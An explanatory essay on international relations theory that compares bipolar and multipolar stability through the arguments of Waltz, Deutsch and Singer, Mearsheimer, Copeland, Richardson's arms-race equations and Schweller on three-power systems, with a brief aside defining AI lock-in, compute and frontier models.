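# Bipolar and multipolar stability, and what the debate implies for US–China rivalry in AI

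## What do polarity and stability mean?

In international relations, polarity is the number of states in the top rank of power. A world with one such state is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. Since 1964, scholars have disputed which arrangement is the most stable, and in particular whether a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. The dispute began over the United States and the Soviet Union, and has returned with the rise of China and its competition with the United States in artificial intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. "Bipolar" has at least two meanings and "stable" at least four, so people who seem to contradict each other have sometimes been answering different questions.

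### Great powers under anarchy

Theories of polarity start from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. A citizen can take a thief to court, but an invaded state has no court or police force that can reliably make the invader leave. Each state therefore has to look after its own security, and has reason to watch how strong the others are even when they intend no harm.

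Some states can do far more than others under these conditions. In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), the political scientist Jennifer Lind adopts Robert Gilpin's description of great powers as the states that set and enforce the basic rules for themselves and lesser states. They draw borders after wars, support protégés with money and diplomacy, and subvert governments that will not cooperate. They also build spheres of influence, regions where one great power limits other states' choices and keeps its rivals out.

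A pole is a state whose capabilities put it in this top rank, clearly above the next states. Lind recounts that Hans Morgenthau called the United States and the Soviet Union "superpowers" because they had the strongest capabilities in the world and the next states were so far behind. But poles need not be close to equal. At its peak the Soviet economy was about 44 percent the size of the American one, and the Soviet Union still kept the United States in a demanding military competition for decades. Earlier great powers competed with a quarter or a third of the leading state's output.

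Scholars disagree about what counts as a capability. Some add up assets such as economic output and military spending. Critics reply that these are only tools, and that power means getting another country to change its behaviour. Others would measure power as statesmen perceive it, since perceptions move them to arm or seek allies. In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman cites evidence that partly reconciles the first and third views. Norman Alcock and Alan Newcombe had studied how students and other citizens in Canada and Latin America judged the power of nations, and found that national output and military spending both predicted those judgments well. Military spending did better when the ratings included countries at war. These findings give some support to counting assets, though statesmen may judge power differently from the people in the study.

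"Balance of power" can mean the distribution of capabilities at a given moment, or the process by which states resist whichever of them threatens to become too strong. States can do this through internal balancing, which is building up their own strength, for instance by raising an army or expanding industry, or through external balancing, which is finding allies. Kenneth Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, observes that states rely on both when there are more than two great powers. With only two, external balancing loses most of its effectiveness because no third state is strong enough to make up for a serious shortfall against the rival, so each has to depend mainly on itself. If balancing fails altogether, the result is hegemony, the dominance of a system by one state that the others cannot check.

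### Four things called stability

The most careful early definition of stability comes from the side that favoured many powers over two. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, define the stability of a system as a probability with four parts:

- The system keeps all its essential characteristics. This is durability of the system.
- No single state becomes dominant.
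- Most of the members survive.
- No large-scale war occurs.

Because the definition uses probabilities, stability is a matter of degree. Neither one bad war nor one quiet decade is enough to prove whether a system was stable.

Durability is the hardest of the four to define because it depends on which characteristics of a system are considered essential. Two scholars can therefore agree on every event since 1945 and still disagree on whether the system lasted. If the number of poles is essential, the collapse of the Soviet Union ended a system. Waltz wrote that changes in polarity and weaponry were big and had effects throughout the system, but did not transform it. For him, the system would be transformed only if the subject could no longer be called international politics.

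The survival of members is easier to observe. Deutsch and Singer cite Arnold Toynbee's account of Italy, where the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. A system can therefore lose a great many members without any one state taking over the whole system. The survival of "most" members also guarantees little to any particular one, so Deutsch and Singer add a second definition of stability for a single nation, as the probability that it keeps its independence and territory without a significant risk of a war for its survival. A small state next to a large one may have little stability in this sense even when the system as a whole is stable.

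Both definitions differ from an older, more mathematical one. Lewis Fry Richardson, who modelled arms races with equations, called a system stable if it returned to its equilibrium after a disturbance. The equilibrium need not be desirable, so two countries that always drifted back to the same very high level of armament would count as stable.

The meaning of "stability" has kept shifting since. When Wayman restated Deutsch and Singer's position twenty years later, he defined stability as the likelihood of remaining in "a steady, peaceful state" and dropped dominance and survival. This definition suited a paper on war, but it is a mistake to treat a finding about war as a finding about stability in general, because the four parts of the original definition can conflict.

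Unipolarity is the clearest case. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with a single great power is peaceful, for two reasons that Lind summarises. The leading state is strong enough to deter others from balancing against it, and its lead is so obvious that potential challengers are unlikely to start a war by misjudging their chances. If he is right, such a world does very well on the absence of large war because it fails on the absence of a dominant state. Critics add that a state with no equal may be tempted to use force often against smaller countries, in which case the peace holds mainly among strong states. Whether this world counts as stable depends on which of the four criteria one cares about, and evidence about the frequency of war can't settle that choice.

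### Power polarity and bloc polarity

"Bipolar" has a similar problem, because people use it both for a world in which two states are much stronger than all others and for a world divided into two hostile camps. During the Cold War of the 1950s, the world fit both descriptions, which made them easy to confuse, but Wayman distinguished between them.

The first is power polarity, the way capabilities are distributed among the strongest states. A system is power bipolar, in his definition, when two dominant and hostile powers are so much stronger than everyone else that each can defend itself without help. His example is the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, each of which could strike back with nuclear weapons, without an ally's help, even after suffering a nuclear attack. In a power multipolar system, capabilities are more evenly spread and hostility is still high.

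Bloc polarity, which Wayman calls cluster polarity, concerns friendship and enmity. He pictures states as points in a space where distance stands for hostility, so that Canada and the United States are close together and Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization are far apart. If nearly all the points are in two tight clusters, the system is bipolar in this sense. In the extreme case, every state is closer to each of its partners than to any member of the other camp. If the points are scattered, the system is multipolar. States in the middle can then carry messages or host talks, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, and opponents on one issue are often partners on another.

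Neither dimension determines the other, so four combinations are possible. According to Wayman, Europe (counting the United States) went through all four in about half a century.

| | Many alignments | Two hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|
| **Several strong powers** | Interwar years, before Hitler's rise | Second World War |
| **Two dominant powers** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

Between the wars there were several strong states and no fixed camps. The Second World War pushed nearly every important state into a fascist or an anti-fascist coalition, but power remained spread out, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each needed the others to defeat the Axis. By the early 1950s two states were far stronger than the rest, and each led a tight alliance. Twenty years later the same two were still far ahead, but their camps had loosened. Wayman sees this loosening partly in the alliances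 themselves and much more in trade and other economic ties.

Wayman includes hostility in the first dimension, even though it is supposed to belong to the second. Two dominant powers on good terms would therefore not strictly count as power bipolar. He also defines "unipolar" by hostility, using it for a system where no states are hostile enough to fear one another. Almost everyone else, including Lind, uses the word for a system with one great power, which is the more useful sense.

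His measure of power, at least, avoids this problem. He calculated the two strongest states' share of all major-power capabilities at roughly five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965. He defined a bloc as a set of major powers that all had defence pacts with one another. Each bloc counted as one pole, as did each major power outside any bloc. He then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. For example, if three of five major powers form a bloc and the other two are on their own, there are three poles and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means there are no blocs.

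The two measures had a correlation of only 0.01 over the whole period, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The bloc measure had a correlation of 0.12 with another index of how unequal the major powers were. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

Some scholars dispute that the concentration of power and the formation of blocs are independent. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing argued in 1977 that two dominant powers tend to produce two camps, as lesser states gather around them, and a later study by David Rapkin, William Thompson and Jon Christopherson found that the two went together from 1948 to 1973. Wayman suggests two ways to reconcile the findings. Concentrated power may create blocs only above a very high threshold, which the world crossed in the late 1940s, or ideology may have driven alliance-making in those years and merely coincided with the concentration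 of power. The near-zero correlation is weak evidence that power never pulls states into camps, because it rests on only about thirty readings and uses treaties as a proxy for hostility. The early 1970s are enough to support the weaker claim that a world can have two dominant powers without two tight camps, since that claim requires only one example.

The distinction also changes how to read the 1964 dispute. Waltz, who thought two powers were safer than many, was writing largely about power polarity. Deutsch and Singer thought the opposite, but they were writing largely about alignments. Wayman concluded that both sides could be right, and his statistics give this some support, more for the twentieth century than for the nineteenth.

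### Permanence as a danger

Deutsch and Singer list durability as part of stability, and so treat it as desirable, but extreme durability can be dangerous. Lock-in occurs when institutions or values become extremely hard to change for a very long time. If those institutions or values are bad, durability makes the order worse. Discussions of whether AI could cause lock-in often use two technical terms. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

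A second great power has two opposite effects on the risk of a permanent order. It can check a would-be hegemon by matching its strength and arming those who resist, and it has strong reasons to do both. But the rivalry also gives each side a motive to discipline its own camp. In the Cold War, as Lind notes, each superpower regarded the other's gains as its own losses, and on that view a wavering ally helps the enemy. Each superpower was also able to impose discipline because, as Wayman explains, a power that can defend itself alone does not vitally need any one ally and can isolate a troublesome one until it gives way. Wayman counts this in favour of peace, because it stops small allies from dragging large ones into war, but it does much less for the ally's freedom. A second pole may therefore prevent one state from ruling everyone and still allow a different kind of lock-in, in which two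 camps each hold their members in place for as long as the rivalry lasts.

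## Why did Waltz hold that two powers are more stable than many?

Classical realists, an older school that explained international politics by the struggle for power, expected several great powers to be safer than two. The political scientist Dale Copeland reconstructs their reasoning. Great powers are rarely exactly equal, and the strongest may be tempted to attack. If there are several, the others can ally to match its strength. With only two, the weaker has no other great power to ally with, so any gap between them is dangerous.

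Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that two powers are more stable because neither can count on anyone else, so both have to pay attention and respond early. *Unrest Assured*, a later article on unipolarity, quotes his definition of stability, which combined how long a system lasts with how peacefully it adjusts to change. His claims were therefore about the durability of the system and about large war, and neither claim required the lesser states to do well.

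### The argument of 1964

Waltz named four features of the Soviet-American contest that he thought limited violence, one of which was that it had no peripheries. When there are many powers, each can leave trouble in a distant country to the others, but when there are only two, a loss for one easily looks like a gain for the other, wherever it happens. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) contrasted the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938 with the Korean crisis of 1950. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain could describe the first as a quarrel among faraway people about whom his country knew nothing. President Truman could not say the same about the Koreans, Waltz wrote, because Americans had to know about them or quickly find out.

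The competition was also wide and intense. Two states that mainly watch each other compete over arms, technology and economic growth as well as territory, and each responds to small changes. This is expensive, but it makes either side less likely to miss a shift in power until it can no longer stop its rival.

Waltz thought that recurrent crises were a good sign, because a crisis happens only when one state resists a change that another is trying to make. If ambitions conflict and there are no crises, probably nobody is resisting. He described the early Cold War as a series of such responses. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, the American promise to support governments under communist pressure. Tighter Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance, and the plan to create a West German government led to the Berlin blockade.

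This part of the argument is hard to test, because a quiet decade and a decade full of crises would both count as peace, so long as no crisis ended in war. Each crisis also carries some risk of ending in war, and that risk adds up when there are many crises.

The last feature was that the two powers were much stronger than every other state. When two states are far ahead, a revolution or a change of allegiance elsewhere does not upset the balance between them. The communist victory of 1949 brought China, the most populous country in the world, into the Soviet camp, and China's break with Moscow around 1960 took it out again. The United States and the Soviet Union remained the two strongest states throughout. In Europe before 1914, by contrast, a war could have been decided by one major ally changing sides.

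### Self-reliance and a known opponent

Waltz generalized these observations in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. With two great powers, each has to rely on internal balancing. He thought this worked better than looking for allies, because a government has much more control over its own factories and army than over another government.

Allies also limit a state's strategy. A state that can change partners has to worry that its partners can too, so it must satisfy its current partners and stay attractive to potential ones. Waltz concluded that flexible alliances make strategy rigid. When alliances are fixed, as they largely are in a two-power world, the leader of each camp can design its strategy around its main rival.

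The political scientist John Mearsheimer extended this argument in *Back to the Future* (1990). The weaker of two powers must close the gap with its own resources, so he expected two-power systems to tend towards equality, which he thought made aggression less tempting. Among several powers, the second-ranked state may look for allies because that is faster and takes fewer of its own resources, and its gap with the leader remains.

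The other advantage is that each side knows who its opponent is. Waltz observed that Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and later Hitler could think, or desperately hope, that a united opposition would not form against them. A Soviet leader could not hope that the United States would stand aside. Mearsheimer adds that two lasting opponents gradually learn how far they can push each other. If alignments keep shifting, states have to work out these limits with each new rival and may misjudge them.

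Waltz also thought the two superpowers had fewer economic quarrels. Very large states have more varied resources and do a smaller share of their business abroad, so the United States and the Soviet Union could mostly leave each other alone. This was true of those two states, but great powers that trade heavily with each other would not get this benefit.

### Suez, 1914 and the 1930s

The Suez crisis of 1956 was Waltz's main example of an alliance leader restraining its allies. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France, acting with Israel, sent troops to take it back. They presented the United States with a fait accompli, hoping it would support them or at least stay out of the way. Washington instead dissociated itself from the operation and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, and the British and French withdrew.

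The United States could do this because, as Waltz put it, Britain and France depended on America for their security much more than America depended on them. A quarrel inside the alliance was unpleasant but did not leave the United States exposed to the Soviet Union. He contrasted this with 1914, when Austria-Hungary also tried to commit a stronger ally. Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse, because Germany would then have been alone in the middle of Europe. Russia had a similar problem with France, since a German victory over France would also have been a defeat for Russia. Any member of either alliance could commit the others to a war, and none could reliably hold the others back.

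In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder gave this pattern its usual name, chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together who all fall when one stumbles off a cliff. They call the opposite failure buck-passing, or leaving others to stop a dangerous state. Their example, also from Waltz, is the 1930s. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Some leaders in both countries later hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would balance each other or fight to the finish.

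According to Waltz, neither failure can arise with two great powers. A superpower does not need any small ally enough to follow it into a disaster, and it cannot leave the job of stopping the other superpower to its small allies, because they are too weak.

Christensen and Snyder accept this but find a gap in the other half of the argument. If many powers can produce both too much loyalty and too little, the number of powers cannot explain which will occur. They explain the difference by what leaders believed about warfare. Before 1914, European leaders thought attack had the advantage, so an ally might fall quickly and needed help at once. Before 1939, they thought defence had the advantage, so an ally could hold out and there was time to let others fight first. Christensen and Snyder argue that both beliefs were mistaken. The danger of a world with many powers therefore depends partly on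 ideas about war, and governments have a better chance of correcting those ideas than of changing the number of great powers.

The historical examples are also less secure than Waltz suggested. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) disputes the logic of chain-ganging and denies that it caused the First World War. Copeland doubts for a different reason that Austria-Hungary dragged Germany into the war. He cites estimates that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined, and argues that its leaders started the war because they expected Germany to decline. If he is right, 1914 is mainly evidence about declining powers and only secondarily about alliances.

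The 1930s fit Waltz's argument better, though domestic politics also mattered. Mearsheimer notes that hostility to communism made Britain and France reluctant to ally with the Soviet Union. Waltz later recalled British prime minister Stanley Baldwin's claim that calling for rearmament in 1935 would have cost his party the next election. Neither obstacle depends on the number of great powers. Suez is still evidence that a much stronger leader can restrain its allies, but one case cannot show how often leaders will want to.

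### Mearsheimer's count of possible wars

Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that the end of the Cold War would make Europe less peaceful, when many people expected the opposite. If both superpowers left Central Europe, he expected Europe to have five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy.

Mearsheimer bases part of his argument on the number of pairs of states that could fight each other, which he calls conflict dyads. The number of pairs among *n* great powers is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so two powers make one pair, three make three, and five make ten. He also counts pairs that include minor powers, and thinks these pairs are less likely to fight when two superpowers dominate the minor powers.

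Having fewer pairs of powers makes war less likely only if the risk in each pair is roughly similar. Suppose each pair has a 1 percent chance of war in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one war is then 1 percent with two powers and about 9.6 percent with five, which form ten pairs. If the single pair is ten times as dangerous as each of the ten, though, the advantage disappears. Waltz himself wrote that each of two great powers is bound to focus its fears on the other and to read the other's defensive measures as offensive, which could make their pair more dangerous. Counting pairs also leaves out how destructive each war would be. Mearsheimer concedes that a war involving only one major power, or none, is likely to be less devastating than one between two major powers, but he adds that local wars tend to spread.

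He also argues that several powers create more situations in which the strong face the weak, because two states can gang up on a third or a great power can bully a small one. Others could join the victim, but they may be too far away, disagree about how to share the burden, or prefer to watch their rivals exhaust each other. He adds that an aggressor can misjudge how many states will eventually oppose it. With only two great powers, ganging up is impossible and the opponent is obvious.

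Mearsheimer calls a system stable if it has no wars and no major crises. Under this definition, unlike Waltz's, the recurrent crises that reassured Waltz count against stability. Mearsheimer says that no empirical study had settled whether two powers are more stable than many, and that his case "rests chiefly on deduction". The European state system always had several great powers from its beginning until 1945, so there was no two-power period to compare.

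### Overreaction

Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact. But he thought the tendency of several powers to miscalculate was worse, because miscalculation can let a threat grow until it draws the great powers into war. Overreaction, he wrote, at worst "costs only money for unnecessary arms and possibly the fighting of limited wars".

This ranking makes sense if stability means the absence of a large war, but it is much less attractive to people who live where the limited wars are fought. It also assumes that an overreaction stays limited. Waltz expected it to, because when two hostile states overshadow all others, each can see the danger of recklessness especially clearly. He observed that the United States and the Soviet Union, both famous for impulsive behaviour, had become cautious when it mattered most. But in 1988 he also gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons, so it is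 hard to know how much of this caution came from having only two powers.

Two of Waltz's claims are also in tension. He said that a superpower can accept the loss of a minor ally because its security depends on its own strength, but that it will respond to threats almost everywhere because nobody else can. Christensen and Snyder try to resolve this by arguing that a superpower should spend on distant allies only in proportion to the power at stake, which is always small. They blame Cold War overreactions on domestic politics and mistaken beliefs.

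This makes the theory more consistent, but if distant places matter so little to a superpower, then a two-power world has peripheries after all, and one of Waltz's four arguments from 1964 is much weaker. The prompt responses that were supposed to stop small threats from growing would then come from beliefs and domestic politics, which can change while the number of powers stays the same. Christensen and Snyder partly accept this when they say that having two powers reduces such problems but does not cure them.

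### A declining power with only one rival

Copeland's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks a major war can be easier to start when there are only two great powers. He first argues that the number of great powers stayed the same throughout the Cold War, so Waltz cannot use it to explain why some years were much more dangerous than others. Copeland looks instead at the great powers' relative strength and how they expect it to change.

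He argues that a rising state has little reason to start a major war, because it can fight later on better terms. A declining state may be secure today but fear that its rival will be able to attack or coerce it in twenty years, and it cannot be sure what the rival will want by then. War now may therefore look safer than waiting, particularly if the decline seems steep and irreversible.

The number of great powers affects how strong the declining state must be before it attacks. When there are several, it may have to fight a coalition, so Copeland expects a major war only if it has a large military lead. When there are two, it has only one rival to beat and no third great power to contain it, so it may attack when it is only about as strong as its rival, or sometimes even when it is weaker.

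Copeland sees danger in two features of bipolarity that Waltz considered advantages. The attacker's calculation is simpler because it has only one enemy, and the victim has no strong allies to call on. Mearsheimer thought that two evenly matched powers were the safest arrangement, but Copeland argues that even odds may be good enough for a state to attack if it expects worse odds later.

The American Interest's *Danger Falling Powers* (2018) recounts that some American strategists, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, reasoned similarly early in the Cold War. They advocated preventive war before the Soviet Union had usable nuclear weapons because they feared that containing Moscow would be impossible afterwards. The United States did not follow this advice, so the episode shows that the temptation existed but not that it was strong enough to cause a war. Copeland argues that in each of the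 key early Cold War crises, the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous period. This fits his account of what makes leaders take risks, though none of these crises became a major war. His direct evidence for war between two equal powers comes from older cases such as Athens and Sparta.

Copeland's argument shows that counting the great powers is not enough to judge how stable a system is, and that a two-power rivalry is likely to be most dangerous when one side thinks its position is in permanent decline. It doesn't prove that two powers are more dangerous on average. A two-power world might give a declining state more reason to attack and still have fewer wars, if it also had fewer miscalculations and fewer pairs of rivals.

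### How long did Waltz expect it to last?

Waltz expected the two-power world to last. In 1979 he thought that superpowers would remain few for a long time because the barriers to becoming one had never been higher. As late as 1988, he wrote that the Cold War was firmly rooted in the structure of postwar politics and would last as long as that structure did. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

Waltz was right about the barriers to newcomers, since no third superpower appeared before 1991. But a two-power system can also end when one of the two stops being a superpower. The self-reliance that Waltz valued may even have made this more likely, because the weaker side had to match a much richer rival largely from its own resources.

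Another problem for the 1988 forecast is that Cold War hostility seems to have faded before the bipolar structure that was supposed to sustain it. When Mearsheimer's article appeared in the summer of 1990, people were already saying that the Cold War was over, but Mearsheimer still counted the Soviet Union as one of Europe's two poles. A defender of Waltz could reply that Soviet power was already declining and Soviet policy was adjusting to the decline, but this makes the change in power more important than the number of powers, which is closer to Copeland's view.

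In 2000, Waltz replied to critics that the change in polarity had not transformed the international system, so the old theory still applied. He had also long held that a theory of the system explains what recurs while the system lasts, and that the causes of change within it lie inside states. On this view, critics should not have expected his theory to predict the Soviet collapse.

This is a reasonable defence of his general theory, but not of his claim that a two-power system is durable. The Cold War's two-power system lasted about 45 years, while Europe had several great powers from the seventeenth century until 1945, although the states in the top rank changed and often fought. Waltz's 1964 definition of stability also included peaceful adjustment, and the evidence supports his claim better on that point, because the two-power system ended without a war between the two powers.

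## Why did Deutsch and Singer hold that many powers are more stable than two?

Deutsch and Singer published their case for many powers in 1964, the same year as Waltz's case for two. Students of diplomacy had long believed that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards several. Deutsch and Singer found this persuasive and tried to explain it with simple arithmetic about how many other states each government has to deal with. This part of their argument is about avoiding large wars, while their less well-known conclusions about the long run are about whether states survive and whether one comes to dominate.

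### Interaction opportunities

Deutsch and Singer counted opportunities for interaction by the number of pairs among *N* powers, *N*(*N* − 1)/2, long before Mearsheimer counted possible wars the same way. These interactions include trade and bargaining as well as quarrels. Two powers have only each other to deal with, but with five, each has four potential partners and may need help on one issue from a state it opposes on another.

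In Wayman's summary, every conflict in a two-power world has the same states on the same sides, so each side comes to see the other as an enemy on every issue. Such fixed hostility develops less easily when today's opponent may be tomorrow's partner. Wayman gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but were kept closer than they would otherwise have been by their shared hostility to Israel.

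Wayman points out that the same example shows a weakness in the argument. A government that feels threatened on one issue has a reason to inflame another issue that divides its opponents. The Soviet Union armed militant Arab governments against Israel and so won their favour, even though they disliked Soviet communism. The Saudi monarchy could protect itself from radical Arabs by funding the same struggle. In both cases, a shared enemy improved one relationship by making another worse.

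The number of pairs is also only the maximum number of useful ties. Before the First World War, Europe had six great powers and so 15 pairs. But Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy were in one alliance, and France, Russia and Britain were aligned against them, so nine of the 15 pairs were between opposing sides. Such a world has few of the cross-cutting ties that are supposed to keep it peaceful, so the argument depends on loose alignments as well as a large number of powers.

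### Divided attention

Deutsch and Singer also argue that a government can only pay attention to so much at once. If it divides all its external attention among the *N* − 1 other powers, each gets an average share of 1/(*N* − 1).

| Number of powers | Pairs | Average share of attention per rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 6 | 15 | 20% |
| 7 | 21 | 16.7% |
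| 8 | 28 | 14.3% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 11.1% |

They then suppose that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it starts behaving in ways that lead towards armed conflict. If the minimum is 15 percent, for example, and states divide their attention evenly, every pair is dangerous with up to seven powers, but no pair is with eight or more. The average share falls by 75 percentage points as the number of powers rises from two to five, but by only another 14 as it rises from five to ten.

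The formula gives an average, but wars depend on relations between particular pairs of states. Ten states could split into five pairs of bitter rivals, with each state giving its rival its full attention. Each state's attention would still average 11.1 percent across the other nine, but the system would contain five two-power rivalries instead of one.

### Does dilution stop an arms race?

Deutsch and Singer thought that divided attention would make escalating arms races less likely. They had in mind the kind of race that Richardson described with a pair of equations:

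d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

*x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. The first country adds arms in response to its rival's (*ky*), slows down as the burden of its own arms grows (*ax*), and has a constant grievance (*g*) that makes it arm regardless. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for the second country. If restraint outweighs reaction (*ab* > *kl*), both countries' arms settle at fixed levels. If *kl* > *ab*, each increase provokes a larger one and arms grow without limit.

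Richardson extended the equations to any number of countries, and the results do not clearly support the multipolar side. In *Lewis Fry Richardson*, a collection edited by Gleditsch (2020), the economist Ron Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country has a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival. Two such countries will reach stable levels of arms, because 0.6 is less than 1. With three, each country reacts to two rivals, for a total of 1.2, so all three keep arming. More powers therefore make the arms race worse if each new power is as alarming as the last.

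Deutsch and Singer's argument assumes instead that a new rival takes attention away from the old ones. The following calculation tests that assumption; it is an illustration and does not come from their paper or from Richardson. Take *N* identical states, each with a total reaction of *K* that it splits evenly, so that its reaction to each rival is *K*/(*N* − 1). If every state has arms of *x*, its rivals together have (*N* − 1)*x*, and the two factors of *N* − 1 cancel:

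d*x*/d*t* = (*K* − *a*)*x* + *g*

For any number of states, arms grow without limit when *K* is greater than *a* and settle at *g*/(*a* − *K*) when *K* is smaller. This holds even if the states start with unequal levels of arms, because the differences between identical states shrink over time.

With *K* = 1.2 and *a* = 1, for example, two states are in a runaway arms race. With three states, each splits its reaction between two rivals, so the reaction within each pair is only 0.6, and any pair would settle down if it were alone. But each state's total reaction is still 1.2, so the three arm just as fast as the two did.

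The result changes if states completely ignore any rival that gets less than 15 percent of their attention. An even split among eight states then reduces every reaction to zero, leaving only grievance and restraint. This would stop the race, but only because of the threshold, and only if states really do spread their attention out. Governments have good reasons to concentrate it on the strongest or most hostile rivals. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, a rule under which the number of smaller navies makes no difference.

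Richardson's own estimates for 1935, which Michael Ward reprints in the Gleditsch collection, also suggest that countries divide their attention very unevenly among their rivals. The estimates cover ten countries, and only 34 of the 90 possible reactions of one country to another are above zero. Germany's largest reaction makes up about 44 percent of its total, while an even split among nine rivals would give each 11 percent. When Ward ran the equations with these estimates and military spending figures from the time, the modelled spending of France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union grew explosively.

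This model describes a world with many powers and a severe arms race, but it is not strong evidence about the real world. Richardson based his estimates on the news, especially British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*, and admitted that the exercise was partly art and perhaps caricature. Ward thinks Richardson underestimated how much high spending discourages further increases. Smith points out that a runaway arms race could in principle end in bankruptcy rather than war.

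### Waltz's answer

Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from Deutsch and Singer about divided attention. According to Wayman, he saw it as a source of the miscalculation he feared in a world of many powers.

Divided attention helps if wars start because two states frighten each other into arming and taking risks, but it is dangerous if wars start because an aggressor expects nobody to stop it. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 seems to fit the first description better, and Hitler's advances in the 1930s fit the second.

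Richardson's equations can't show whether two powers or many are more stable, because they leave out deterrence. In his model, one country's arms always cause the other to arm more and never lead it to back down. Richardson said the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Deutsch and Singer's attention argument gives a reason to expect fewer spirals of hostility in a world with many powers, but no reason to expect fewer wars of opportunity.

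### Why many powers may not stay many

Deutsch and Singer concluded that even a multipolar system whose members follow the rules of balance-of-power policy is "self-destroying" in the long run, because great powers sometimes lose wars, break up or fall behind. If no new powers replace them, their number can only go down, eventually to two and then to one. Their example was the shrinking number of Italian city states.

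Suppose, for illustration, that each great power has a 0.5 percent chance of dropping out in any year and that none is replaced. A system of five powers would, on average, lose its first after 40 years, its second after another 50, and its third after another 67, leaving two after about 157 years. A system of ten would take about 286 years to fall to two, less than double the time. Losses become less frequent as fewer powers remain, but they are not reversed.

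On these numbers, a two-power system would last 100 years on average, longer than a five-power system would last before losing its first member. But the five-power system would take about 257 years to shrink to a single power. The two-power system is therefore more stable if stability means that the number of poles stays the same, and the five-power system is more stable if it means that no single state dominates. Both comparisons assume that each power is equally safe in either system, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

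The assumption that nobody takes the place of lost powers is also doubtful. Sweden, Spain and the Netherlands all dropped out of the top rank in Europe, but Prussia and Russia rose into it, which is partly why Europe kept several great powers for so long. Morton Kaplan had already included replacement in his *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the book that popularised models of two-power and many-power systems. He listed six rules that the main powers would have to follow to keep a balance of power going:

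- Try to become stronger, but negotiate rather than fight.
- Fight rather than miss a chance to become stronger.
- Stop fighting rather than eliminate another main power.
- Oppose any state or coalition that threatens to dominate the rest.
- Restrain states that want to organise the system on supranational principles.
- Let a defeated power back in, or admit a new one in its place, and treat every main power as an acceptable partner.

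Kaplan thought that such a system needed at least five main powers. The third and sixth rules preserve that number, and the European powers followed them in 1815, when they left France as a great power after defeating Napoleon. But these rules often conflict with what a victorious state wants. A winner that spares its enemy gives up territory it could have taken and may have to fight again, and no authority can make it stop fighting. In 1945, by contrast, the victors occupied Germany and then divided it for more than forty years. So Kaplan's rules describe how a system of many powers could last, but they give little reason to think that states will follow them when doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

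Deutsch and Singer still preferred many powers because they judged tight bipolar systems to be substantially less stable in the short and long run. They hoped that a move towards more powers in the 1960s would give humanity time to find a more dependable basis for world order. Their comparison was with two rigid blocs, so it does not necessarily apply to two great powers with loose alignments.

This hope depended on governments being able to slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons. Their argument also set aside the effects of radical changes in weaponry. But a state that wants to rank with nuclear-armed powers has a strong reason to get nuclear weapons itself. China tested its first in October 1964, within months of the paper's publication. Having more independent powers therefore tends to make it harder, though not impossible, to reduce the number of nuclear powers.

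### The problem with three

The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) that a system of three powers is especially dangerous, an exception to the idea that more powers mean less danger. When three powers are about equally strong, any two can defeat the third, which cannot arm fast enough to make up the difference and has no other great power to ally with. Any friendship between two of them therefore threatens the third's survival. This danger does not exist with two powers, and with five the threatened power can look for other allies.

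Suppose instead that the three powers are unequal, with 9, 6 and 3 units of strength. The two weaker powers together exactly match the strongest, so they have good reason to stay allied. If the weakest instead helps the strongest destroy the middle one, and they divide its 6 units four to two, they end up with 13 and 5. The weakest is now stronger than before, but it is alone with a rival more than twice as strong.

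R. Harrison Wagner drew the opposite conclusion in 1986. He argued that three powers can be very stable because if one absorbed another, the third could not restore the balance. The third therefore has to help the victim, and a potential attacker can foresee this. Wagner's argument depends on the third power acting in time and not leaving others to resist the attacker as Britain and France did in the 1930s.

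Schweller's main case was the Second World War, in which he counted Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Eastern Europe, which freed Germany to attack Poland and then France without having to fight the Soviet Union. This is the sort of deal he thought made three powers dangerous. But the world may have had more than three poles in 1939. Many observers thought France's army was at least a match for Germany's, and if France or Britain counts as a pole, the pact is evidence about systems of four or more powers rather than three.

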